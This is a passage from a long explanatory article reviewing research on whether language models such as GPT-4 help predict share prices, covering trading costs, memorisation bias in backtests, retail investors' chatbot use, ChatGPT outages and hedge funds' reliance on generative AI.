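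In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tried to measure how much such an advantage could earn. The latest version, from October 2025, uses 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies, published between October 2021 and May 2024.

### A score for every headline

The researchers used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, with no additional financial training. They gave it one headline at a time and told it to act as a financial expert. It had to answer YES if the news was good for the company's share price in the short term, NO if it was bad and UNKNOWN if it was uncertain, and then give a one-sentence reason. The researchers scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

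In December 2023, for example, a headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial scoring program rated the news as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

About 82% of the headlines came out before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m. For these, the researchers simulated buying shares in companies with good news when the market next opened, short selling shares in those with bad news, and closing every position at the end of the day.

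By the opening, shares with good scores had already risen by an average of 1.27% since the previous close, and shares with bad scores had fallen by 1.79%. GPT-4 had evidently scored the headlines accurately, but about nine-tenths of the total price movement came before the portfolio's first trade, so the portfolio could not profit from that part. Prices then drifted further in the same direction, and the portfolio earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

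Short sales after bad news earned 26 of the 34 basis points, and purchases after good news only 8. The drift was also much stronger for small companies. When a headline scored one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, the share returned an extra 0.49% that day if the company was smaller than four-fifths of those on the New York Stock Exchange, and 0.09% otherwise. Fewer professionals follow small companies, and short selling is expensive, so mispricing lasts longer in both cases. Prices adjusted to earnings reports and clinical trial results almost at once, but drifted after news about dividends and insiders' dealings in their own company's shares.

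### What trading costs leave

Before trading costs, the portfolio gained about 700% over the 32 months. But it replaced nearly all its holdings each day, for a daily turnover of about 190%, so each basis point in the cost of buying and later selling a share reduced the day's return by about 1.9 basis points.

| Cost of buying and selling again | Left of the 34 basis points a day | Total gain over 32 months |
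|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | About 700% |
| 5 basis points | 24.5 | Over 300% |
| 10 basis points | 15 | Over 100% |
| 20 basis points | −4 | None |

The strategy breaks even at a cost of about 18 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang concluded that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could carry it out. Large orders would push prices against the trader, especially in the small companies where the drift is strongest. Someone who never sells short would earn 8 basis points a day before costs, so a cost of 10 would result in a loss.

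Nobody could have earned the full 700% anyway, because this version of GPT-4 did not exist for the first 17 months of the period.

### Larger models and shrinking returns

The researchers gave the same headlines to 11 other models and compared the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's average return by how much the return varies, so a higher ratio means a steadier profit. Before costs, GPT-4's portfolio had a yearly ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. The ratios for GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT, small models from 2018 and 2019, were negative. Lopez-Lira and Tang infer that a model must reach a certain level of ability before its reading of the news is worth trading on.

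Larger models did not always do better, however. DistilBART-MNLI is far smaller than Llama 2 but had a higher ratio, 1.26. The GPT-3.5 strategy earned 29 basis points a day, not much less than the GPT-4 strategy's 34. Its ratio was lower than GPT-4's partly because it shorted only about six stocks a day, while the GPT-4 strategy shorted 20, which spread the risk more widely.

GPT-4's ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The decline is consistent with a growing number of traders using language models to read the news, but Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence only suggestive. The timing fits that explanation less well because the largest drop came before most people had access to ChatGPT, although some professional funds had begun to use generative AI in 2022. The first figure also covers only three months.

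Whatever the cause, little profit was left by 2024. A trading cost of 10 basis points lowered the ratio for the whole period from 2.97 to 1.29. A similar reduction would have eliminated the 2024 profit.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Tests on old news have a serious flaw. A recent model shown a headline from 2020 may have learned from later articles what the share did next. If so, it is partly recalling the outcome instead of forecasting it, which is useless to someone trading today. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this by using only headlines published after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but many other studies use older news.

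Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure the problem. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They then asked whether the share had gone up or down that day, and allowed the model to answer that it did not know. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% without seeing any news. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares rose roughly 318% on the 29th.

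The researchers then had the model score 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad. They compared the scores with the next day's returns, taking account of R, the combined probability that the model had given to "up" and "down" when it saw only the name and date. R is close to 1 if the model thinks it remembers the outcome and close to 0 if it does not. On average,

extra return for a score one step higher = 0.141% + 0.162% × R

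The scores seemed more than twice as valuable when the model had full confidence in its recall of the outcome (0.303%) as when it had no recall of it (0.141%).

For dates in 2024, after the training data ended, the memory disappeared, and R never reached 0.0001 in 7,806 questions. The model's scores still predicted returns, with an extra 0.436% for each step up in score. Memory had therefore inflated the historical results but did not account for all of them. The 2024 figure is higher, but it comes from a single year and different news, so it doesn't show that the model had improved. It is, however, evidence against the idea that traders with chatbots had already eliminated the drift.

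Another approach is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) examined three families of such models, including one of the same name. In two of the families, versions that had seen later text seemed significantly better at predicting returns. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a test called FINSABER, in which much of the profit from language models disappeared once researchers corrected for such leaks and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only companies that still exist.

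Researchers can also hide companies' names from the model, though other details may still identify the companies. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), models traded shares from China's CSI 300 index with identifying details masked. Their returns came largely from movements of the whole market or of broad groups of similar shares. One model's skill at picking individual shares was close to zero, and the others' was negative.

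### Tests on recent news

Testing a model only on news published after its training avoids the memory problem but leaves a short test period, which starts over with each new model. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies, found that researchers were inconsistent about preventing leaks and about reporting trading costs and limits on how much a strategy can invest.

In *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, Kirtac (2026) trained a small version of Llama 3 on financial news up to 2023 and tested it on 190,236 articles from June 2024 to January 2026. Each purchase or sale cost 5 basis points, and no trade could exceed 10% of a share's daily trading volume. The Sharpe ratio after costs was 2.85, but it fell to 0.92 when he repeated the test with free public data.

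Some of Kirtac's figures are hard to reconcile. A comparison strategy based on a word list supposedly gained an average of 0.08% a day but lost 9% overall, although daily gains of that size would have produced a total gain of about 30%. The test also provides little evidence about off-the-shelf models, because an ordinary chatbot user does not have hundreds of thousands of articles to train one on.

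In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk of Spain's securities regulator tested ordinary chatbots in real time. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and selling short the five lowest-scoring.

| How the researchers used the chatbots | Average monthly return above the index | Shares classified correctly |
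|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions, with people correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Simple questions produced returns statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even when detailed instructions specified which financial measures to look up and how much weight to give each, a chatbot might use the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of the Spanish firm Amadeus IT Group, or treat a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign. Newer versions made fewer of these mistakes but still made some as of January 2026.

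These results suggest that skill in using the tool matters more than access to it. But the test lasted only ten months, and correcting the errors did not increase the proportion of shares that the chatbots classified correctly. The higher return came from the ten shares at the extremes, where a few lucky choices make a large difference.

Other live tests have been less encouraging. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that leading models lost money in DeepFund, which tests fund management in real time. But models can make very different trades when they repeat the same task, so a single live run proves little, whether it ends in a profit or a loss.

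### The Federal Reserve's minutes

If language models help traders read, prices should respond faster to documents that are hard to understand. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes long, technical minutes of its interest-rate meetings. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 compared the S&P 500's movement in the first 45 seconds after the minutes were released with its movement after 15 minutes. In recent years, the early movement had become a better guide to the later one. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) dates this change from 2017 and links it to the introduction of language models.

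The original report offers only weak support for that link. The IMF split its data at the 2017 publication of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, five years before ChatGPT came out. GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT used the transformer in the years between, but in Lopez-Lira and Tang's tests they could not even interpret headlines reliably. They probably could not have understood the Federal Reserve's minutes in 45 seconds without much extra training.

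The comparison also uses only 15 releases from before the paper and 15 from after it, because the IMF excluded releases that moved the index by 0.2% or less. Faster computers and older text-reading software could have produced the same change.

### The same answers for everyone

A tool that anyone can use gives an advantage only to people who use it before most others do or act on its answers faster. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model, traders profit from the gap between the market price and the value implied by the language model's reading. Each trader who acts on the reading narrows that gap, leaving less profit for the next. People who give the same headline to the same model get similar answers, so each can expect to earn far less than a sole user would, like the identically informed traders in Kyle's model.

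More powerful reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because it takes time. *The Price of Thought* (2026) describes a simulation by Cheng and colleagues in which traders had to choose between better decisions and faster ones.

Traders with equal access to the model still face different trading costs, so one can profit and another lose money by trading on the same GPT-4 scores.

Some news may stay useful for much longer than a day or two. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, removed the part of the news that was predictable from a share's existing characteristics. The remaining part predicted returns up to 18 months ahead, partly because investors reacted too little to negative and numerical news. A trader using such a signal can trade less often and does not need to act as quickly. But separating the surprising part from the predictable part takes data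 and statistical work that a chatbot subscription does not include.

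## Ordinary investors with chatbots

Many retail investors now ask chatbots about their investments. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 of them. Of these, 47% had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to make sense of financial information or to help choose investments, although 41% of the users did so only rarely. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites surveys from 2026 that put the proportion of users at 54% to 70%.

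About half of the people in the 2024 survey expected AI to put other investors on more equal terms with professionals. Researchers can test this because ChatGPT became available to everyone on the same day, 30 November 2022, and because it sometimes has outages.

### Trades that agree with an AI score

After publishing their quarterly earnings, companies usually hold a conference call with analysts. Anyone can listen or read the transcript, but transcripts average about 7,000 words, and some professionals had software to analyse them long before ChatGPT. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study in which Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou used ChatGPT to score 19 years of these calls by how positive they were. They then measured how closely the scores were followed by the trades of retail investors and of short sellers,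 whom they chose to represent sophisticated institutions.

Suppose one company's call gets a good score and another's gets a bad one. If retail investors mostly buy the first company's shares and sell the second's, their trades are aligned with the scores. If they buy both equally, there is no alignment.

Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025) found that before ChatGPT's release, short sellers' trades were aligned with the scores and retail investors' trades were not. After the release, retail trades moved towards the scores and short sellers' trades moved away from them. The retail alignment almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages, so some other change in late 2022 probably did not cause it.

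Investors who agree with the scores do not necessarily earn more. The scores predicted returns both before and after the release, and prices did not later reverse. An investor who began to follow them should have gained something before costs, but the amount depends on when the investor traded. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's tests, about nine-tenths of the price reaction to overnight headlines came before the market opened. Someone who pastes a transcript into a chatbot the next day may agree with the score and still pay a price that already reflects it.

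The short sellers' results are also hard to interpret. Martin thinks they had probably used machine learning since about 2010, but an analyst who understood a call without any software would also tend to agree with an accurate score. ChatGPT's training data may also have included what later happened to a company whose 2015 call it was scoring. If so, anyone who traded that share successfully would seem to agree with the score. Short sellers later moved away from the scores, which could mean that they had lost an advantage or had found better tools. They had reason to look for better tools, because the researchers found that ChatGPT's scores predicted returns better than those of FinBERT, an older language model that many institutions used.

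Few retail investors seem to have used AI on the calls directly. In the survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, 12.8% of AI users, or about 6% of all respondents, had used it on a transcript. Either a small but active group changed the overall pattern of retail trading, or the scores also reflect what people learned by asking chatbots about news articles, which 40% of AI users had done.

### Companies with complicated reports

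If chatbots help outsiders understand companies, they should help most where reports are hard to read. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes how Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh tested this with a measure they call the Coverage Score Average. The score measures how well an AI system can interpret a company's reports and make them useful to a non-expert. Companies with detailed, complex reports tend to score higher because a chatbot has more to explain.

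After ChatGPT's release, companies with high scores saw less informed trading, lower trading costs, and less volatile short-term returns. Comparing companies with different scores is more convincing than comparing the whole market before and after the release, because all of these companies faced the same changes in interest rates and investors' mood.

Researchers estimate informed trading from orders and prices. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, it corresponds to m, the fraction of traders who are informed. If m falls from 10% to 8%, the spread narrows from 2 to 1.6. This could happen because some informed traders lose their advantage when others begin to understand the same reports. But m also falls to 8% if 25 uninformed traders join for every 100 existing traders, even though the informed traders know as much as before.

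The release may have both attracted new traders and improved investors' understanding. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises a comparison of US shares in the year before and the year after it. At companies with plenty of public information, trading volume rose, which fits the first effect, and prices became more efficient, which fits the second. Both measures changed less or not at all at companies with little public information.

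### What the reader brings to the summary

Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So tested whether AI summaries help some people more than others. According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, they used a few initial questions to divide participants into sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. They had ChatGPT write two summaries of each earnings call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience of investing in shares. They randomly gave each participant raw transcripts, the simpler summaries or the more advanced ones. The calls came from 200 companies between 2010 and 2022, with the names removed.

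Participants rated how likely each company's earnings were to rise the following year, from −5 (sure to fall) to 5 (sure to rise). Muhn (2025), in *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, the registered plan for the experiment, gives the formula for scoring these answers:

accuracy = −|outcome − (answer/10 + 0.5)|

The outcome is 1 if earnings per share rise and 0 if they do not. An answer of 3 becomes 0.8, so the error is 0.2 if earnings rise and 0.8 if they do not. Someone who always answers 0 has an error of 0.5.

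Compared with raw transcripts, summaries that matched the reader's level reduced the average forecast error by 18% for sophisticated participants and by 7% for the others, which widened the gap between the groups.

The two groups read different summaries, which may explain part of the difference. A summary that leaves out accounting details is easier to follow but may omit information needed for a good forecast. The percentages also refer to earnings forecasts, not trading profits.

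### Who asks what

Blankespoor and colleagues measured sophistication by the number of accounting and finance courses people had taken. Those with more courses were more likely to use AI and, if they used it, did so more often. They were also more likely to use it for calculations, for comparing companies, and for reading earnings releases, transcripts and analysts' reports. Among all users, only 21% had asked AI to calculate a financial ratio and 14% to compare companies or industries, while 44% had asked for an explanation and 41% for the definition of a financial term.

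Less sophisticated investors were more likely to ask for a recommendation. In the part of the survey that included this option, 27% of users had done so. Simple questions like these produced no significant gain in the Spanish test by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk. When Blankespoor and colleagues tried such requests, chatbots often cited analysts' ratings and price targets, so the people asking may at least have seen analysis they would otherwise have missed.

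The survey drew on an online research panel and on customers of the brokerage app Public, who probably know more about technology than most investors. The researchers also examined 40,000 questions customers had asked Alpha, the app's chatbot. A typical one was "How healthy are their margins?" As in the survey, the most common requests were to explain or interpret something.

*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.7 million questions about shares that users asked on one of China's biggest general AI platforms in the first half of 2024. In about 78% of the questions, users asked the chatbot to interpret or connect information, but only 3.3% were requests for a summary, according to HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. People who used the platform more, or who mentioned financial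 measures more often, asked more analytical questions.

Users also seemed to learn from the answers. If an early answer mentioned return on equity, for example, the user was more likely to ask about it later. This could narrow differences in skill over time, but 40% of users asked only one question about shares and just 8.5% asked more than 20, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. Long answers also made users less likely to continue, which gives platforms a reason to keep answers short. The researchers have no evidence that users became better investors.

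### Index funds or Nvidia

A chatbot can help retail investors without giving them an information advantage. Baldinger studied customers of Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. According to *Your Portfolio on AI*, by her doctoral adviser, Gupta (2026), her data link each customer's questions to later trades and include accounts held elsewhere.

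Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare the changes in their portfolios with those of people who had not yet started. Using it raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return investors lost to poor diversification by an average of 43 basis points, or $215 on a $50,000 portfolio. The least diversified investors gained 101 basis points. Some customers may have opened the assistant because they already planned to reorganise their savings, in which case it would have caused only part of these changes.

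These investors did not get better at judging what a share was worth. They needed to judge it less often.

Other requests produce very different advice. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several chatbots every day from August 2025 for shares that would beat a market index over the next year. According to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia, while Gemini's typical portfolio held four or five. The chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company in the researchers' database.

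Over six months, the recommended portfolios returned 1.75 percentage points more than the S&P 500. When the researchers compared each stock with those of companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the difference fell to 0.64 points and was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who followed the advice would have taken a large risk on a few technology companies without evidence that the advice reflected skill in choosing them.

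The way people phrase their questions can affect their wealth. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for financial advice and gave these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Most of the advice was conventional, such as holding diversified share funds, reducing them with age and keeping larger savings. But it varied with the writer's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. The model recommended different proportions of shares to men and women, and two-thirds of that difference came from what they wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers added a gender label to otherwise identical requests.

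### When ChatGPT stops working

Surveys depend on what investors report, and investors who choose to use ChatGPT differ from those who don't. A ChatGPT outage avoids both problems because it takes the tool away from everyone at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If trading changes during the outage, some traders were probably relying on ChatGPT.

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major outages that occurred during US trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, or about 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. With only eight outages, one or two unusually quiet afternoons could affect the estimate.

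The pattern of the drop makes chance a less likely explanation. Trading volume fell most at companies that had published news just before or during an outage, when traders had something new to interpret. The decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research before trading. Orders that depended on it directly would have stopped at once.

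The drop was also larger for companies with more transient institutional owners, institutions that trade often and hold shares briefly. Chong reports that volume fell more among institutions than among retail investors. Professionals seem to have been using the public chatbot within nine months of its release, and perhaps getting more from it than ordinary investors were. The ownership result is indirect, however, because shares that attract fast-trading institutions may attract active retail traders too.

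A later study supports the same point. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6%. If retail investors account for a fifth of all trading, this would lower total volume by only 1.1%, so most of a 6% or 10% drop would have to come from other traders. The two studies cover different periods, but the gap between 1.1% and even 6% is large.

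The finding by Chang and her co-authors that retail trades moved towards AI scores doesn't contradict this. Retail investors can reach the level professionals were at in 2021 while professionals, who have more data and staff, use the same chatbot to move further ahead. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than other hedge funds.

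### Cheaper trading, or dearer?

Cheng and colleagues found that during ChatGPT outages, each order moved the price less and returns varied less. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) also found that spreads narrowed. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer informed traders were in the market. But narrower spreads during outages also suggest that ChatGPT normally makes trading more expensive, whereas Aghbabali and his co-authors found that trading costs at companies with complex reports fell after its release.

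The time scale may explain the difference. In the first hour after an announcement, people with a working chatbot can understand it sooner than others, so a market maker is more likely to lose money by trading with them. Over several months, so many people can use the same tool to understand a company's reports that few have an advantage left. The Chinese data fit the short-term part of this explanation, since spreads were wider and signs of informed trading were stronger when people asked more questions about a company. But these are only correlations, and important news could cause both the questions and the wider spreads.

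Cheng and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. Cheng cautioned in his interview with Lee that this result comes from a time when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT.

### Many investors with the same answer

Retail investors make many mistakes that partly cancel out, because one person buys a share for a bad reason while another sells it for a different bad reason. If they all ask the same chatbot, they may all make the same mistake. Herding usually means that people copy one another, but these investors could herd without knowing what others are doing.

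Suppose 10,000 retail investors each buy or sell 100 shares at random. Their purchases and sales nearly balance, leaving a typical net order of 10,000 shares. If 500 of them instead follow the same chatbot answer, and that answer contains no real information about the share, the typical net order rises to about 51,000 shares. In Kyle's model, a single informed trader's expected profit then rises from $10,000 to $51,000, at the expense of uninformed traders.

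The study tested for herding by measuring how closely shares move together. Within industries, a single common movement could explain 20.8% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 14.1% during outages. For the whole market, the share fell from 17.0% to 11.4%. Measures of disagreement among investors, based on trading volume, rose during outages.

She then checked whether the shared trades were right. The price change from an informed trade should last, while the change from an overreaction should reverse. When ChatGPT was available, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after net selling by retail investors, then reversed over the next three to five days. This pattern weakened during outages, especially for companies with little recent news, where chatbots have less material and may give more uniform answers. But most of the differences were significant only at the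 10% level, a weak standard, and retail buying showed no such reversal. The evidence that ChatGPT leads people into mistaken trades is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them trade alike.

Like Cheng and his co-authors, He found that orders moved prices less during outages, by 15% in her study. She explains it differently. Retail investors often buy shares that have just fallen and sell those that have just risen, which helps other people trade. They did this more during outages, so she suggests that they do it less when ChatGPT is working. Both explanations could be partly true. The lack of a reversal in the study of earnings calls favours Cheng's view that ChatGPT brings information into prices, at least for that kind of news.

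The largest estimate in He's study warrants caution. The part of volatility that comes from market-wide movements was 27.5% lower during outages, which seems a lot for retail investors losing one chatbot for an hour or two. These movements are common to all shares, so data on thousands of shares provide little more evidence about them than the 21 outages themselves. Professionals who also lost access may account for some of the effect. The study had no records of individual accounts or of what people asked, and some users may have switched to another chatbot.

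Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six leading language models to judge news headlines and found that the models often disagreed because they reasoned differently about causes. Retail investors traded more in the shares on which the models disagreed. But when asked for a whole portfolio, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all favoured large, successful technology companies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026). Switching to a rival chatbot may therefore help an investor avoid a shared misreading of one headline, but it may do less to stop them buying the same technology shares as everyone else, such as Nvidia.

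### AI-written posts on two investment forums

Investors also encounter AI analysis in other people's posts. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared two US forums from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays authors for investment articles and has a team of more than 60 editors that reviews each article before publication. WallStreetBets, a forum on Reddit, publishes posts without prior review and has much weaker moderation.

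The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that software had written each text. The average probability was close to zero on both forums before ChatGPT's release. It reached 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, then declined after the site began to discourage AI-written articles. It had risen to 7.1% on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024.

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
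|---|---|---|
| When authors used AI more | When covering a company for the first time in six months, or one with little news | After heavy retail buying |
| Readers' comments afterwards | Disagreement fell by 10% | Tone followed that of the post |
| Market afterwards | Spreads narrowed | Volume and volatility rose |
| Extreme price jumps | Less common | 44% more likely within a week |

On Seeking Alpha, shares gained an average of 35 basis points in the week after a very positive AI-written article, and the gain did not later reverse. Other articles on the site did not predict returns. Retail investors' purchases of the shares covered also became a better predictor of later returns, so some readers seem to have learned something useful. On WallStreetBets, AI-written posts did not make retail trades more informative, and they may mainly have made excitement about a rising share more persuasive.

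Editors may partly explain the contrast, since they can reject an article that is fluent but wrong. But the audiences also differ. Seeking Alpha's average retail user reports a household income of $321,000 and $1.5 million to invest, while people on WallStreetBets tend to be less experienced and sometimes post screenshots of their riskiest trades. The study cannot establish that the AI-written posts caused the price jumps, because authors on WallStreetBets turned to AI after retail buying had surged.

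## Professional funds with AI

Hedge funds rarely explain how they trade, so outsiders usually cannot look up which of them use ChatGPT or what they earn from it. But larger investment firms must report their US shareholdings to the SEC every quarter. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Jinfei Sheng, Zheng Sun, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang used these reports to measure how closely the trades of 644 hedge fund companies followed ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls between 2016 and September 2024.

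### Inferring AI use from trades

The researchers had ChatGPT read the transcript of each call and answer 14 questions about the next quarter, such as whether the company expected a change in its revenue, employment or cost of capital. Each answer became a score between −1 (a decrease) and 1 (an increase).

For every fund and quarter, they then tried to explain which shares the fund had bought and sold. They started with five ordinary facts about each company, including its size, its profitability and changes in analysts' recommendations. They then repeated the calculation with ChatGPT's 14 scores added. R² is the proportion of the variation in a fund's trades that such a calculation explains, so

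reliance on generative AI = R² with the scores − R² without them

If the five facts explain 10% of the variation and adding the scores raises this to 36%, the fund's reliance is 0.26, which is also the sample average.

The researchers estimated how many funds used the technology by counting those whose R² rose more than chance would likely explain. About 3% of funds passed this test even before 2021, so the researchers subtracted a small allowance for false positives. In 2025 they also surveyed 33 of the funds.

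| By the end of | Using generative AI, inferred from trades | Using it, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3% before the allowance | 6% |
| 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | Over 40% | 33% |
| 2024 | Nearly 60% | 63% |

The survey is small (21% is seven funds), but the two columns agree well. Of the funds that used generative AI, 91% used it to process text or data such as news and earnings calls. Some funds could start using it before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 because OpenAI had offered programmers an earlier version of the underlying model since March.

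### Returns before and after mid-2022

Sheng and colleagues compared the returns of funds with different levels of reliance on AI before and after mid-2022. With their fullest adjustment for risk, the shares of a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance returned about 0.16 percentage points a quarter less than those of a fund at the 25th percentile before mid-2022, and about 0.65 points more afterwards. That is an improvement of 0.81 points a quarter, or about 3.3 points a year, though roughly a fifth of it made up the earlier shortfall.

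Other adjustments for risk give improvements of between 0.45 and 0.87 percentage points a quarter. Multiplied by four and rounded, this is the study's main result, an abnormal return 2% to 4% a year higher. The result compares hedge funds that rely heavily on generative AI with those that rely on it lightly, although the study's summary presents it as a comparison of funds that adopted the technology with those that did not.

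The researchers calculated these returns by assuming that each fund kept the shares it reported at the end of one quarter until the end of the next. They left out short sales, trades within the quarter, trading costs and fees, so these are not the returns that the funds' clients received. The average fund's reported shares also did about 1.6% a quarter worse than the risk adjustment predicted, so an improvement of less than one point would still have left such a fund behind.

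### Which funds gained

Large, old and frequently trading hedge fund companies earned more when they relied on generative AI, while small, young and less active ones had no significant gain. The differences between the top and bottom fifths of the sample on each characteristic were statistically significant. Even the small companies in the sample were big enough to have to report their holdings, so the result may not apply to the smallest hedge funds.

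Hedge funds seem to gain much more from AI when they have staff with AI skills. Sheng and colleagues used job advertisements to identify funds that had recruited such people before ChatGPT's release. A rise of one standard deviation in reliance on AI was associated with an extra 0.25% in quarterly return at funds without these staff and 1.32% at funds with them. In the survey, more than 70% of funds said a lack of in-house expertise was at least a moderate problem, and a similar proportion said the same about fitting the tools into their existing work. The chatbot is cheap, but a fund also needs people who can test its answers and combine them with other data.

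Mutual funds and other investment firms that don't run hedge funds also came to rely more on generative AI. Their abnormal returns did not improve significantly after mid-2022, and their returns before adjusting for risk fell slightly as reliance grew. Those that traded most may have benefited, but the evidence is weak. Sheng and colleagues suggest that mutual funds have narrower mandates and closer supervision, and that hedge funds can draw on better data and trade faster.

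Hedge funds benefited most from scores about individual companies, especially scores on companies' plans for wages, employment and investment. Scores about the wider economy helped less consistently. This is plausible because the tool's main strength is reading thousands of transcripts, more than any team of analysts could cover.

At first, the advantage showed up in trading costs. In 2022, spreads were wider on shares that high-reliance hedge funds owned more heavily, and the effect was seven times as large on earnings announcement days. The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's model would also widen spreads if customers suddenly became better at understanding an announcement. By 2024, when more than half of hedge funds used the technology, the effect had disappeared, and spreads on these shares may even have been narrower than on others.

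Sheng and colleagues also conclude that prices adjusted to earnings news faster. Shares that high-reliance funds owned more heavily had higher returns on the day of an announcement and the day after, and lower returns over the following 60 days. But the calculation tests only whether these shares rose more, not whether they responded more strongly to a given earnings surprise. The same pattern could mean that they rose too far and then fell back.

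### What else the measure could pick up

Amit Goyal, a finance professor who discussed *Generative AI and Asset Management* at a conference in May 2025, pointed out that no fund can have a reliance of zero, because adding any 14 numbers to a calculation makes it fit past trades better, even if the numbers are random.

This effect is larger for funds that hold fewer shares. If the calculation for a fund covers 60 shares, 14 random scores explain on average about 26% of the variation that the five ordinary facts leave unexplained. With 200 shares, they explain about 7%. Funds with few holdings therefore tend to score high on reliance whether or not they have used ChatGPT.

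The estimates of how many funds used generative AI allow for this, but the main comparison of returns does not. Comparing the same measure before and after mid-2022 removes any permanent difference between funds with few holdings and funds with many, but not a change in that difference, for instance if concentrated portfolios happened to do well in 2023. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with early adopters, which had to both pass the statistical test and have high reliance, and found similar results.

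Goyal also noted that the measure ignores direction. A fund that consistently sold stocks that ChatGPT rated highly would count as relying on it. The measure also uses scores from one quarter's calls to explain trades in the next quarter, so it could miss a fund that read a transcript and traded the same afternoon.

Goyal's most interesting objection is that more funds should have passed the test before 2022. ChatGPT's scores predict returns, and the trades of skilled hedge funds presumably do too, so the two should have agreed to some extent even in 2017, when nobody could have used ChatGPT. Yet hardly any funds passed the test then. Goyal concluded that either the scores or the funds must have been worse at forecasting before 2022 than he had assumed, although he still believed the study's central result.

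The sudden rise in 2022 is hard to explain by skill alone, but AI was not the only thing that changed that year. Inflation and interest rates also rose sharply, and several of the 14 questions are about wages, prices and the cost of capital. Funds that never used a chatbot may have started paying more attention to what companies said about these subjects.

In the survey, which provides the most direct check, funds that reported using generative AI had higher reliance, but only by 0.034 to 0.045. The gap between the high-reliance and low-reliance funds in the earlier comparison is 0.321, about seven to nine times as large. Most of that gap must come from something other than whether a fund uses AI. It could be how heavily the fund uses it, how many shares the fund holds, or chance.

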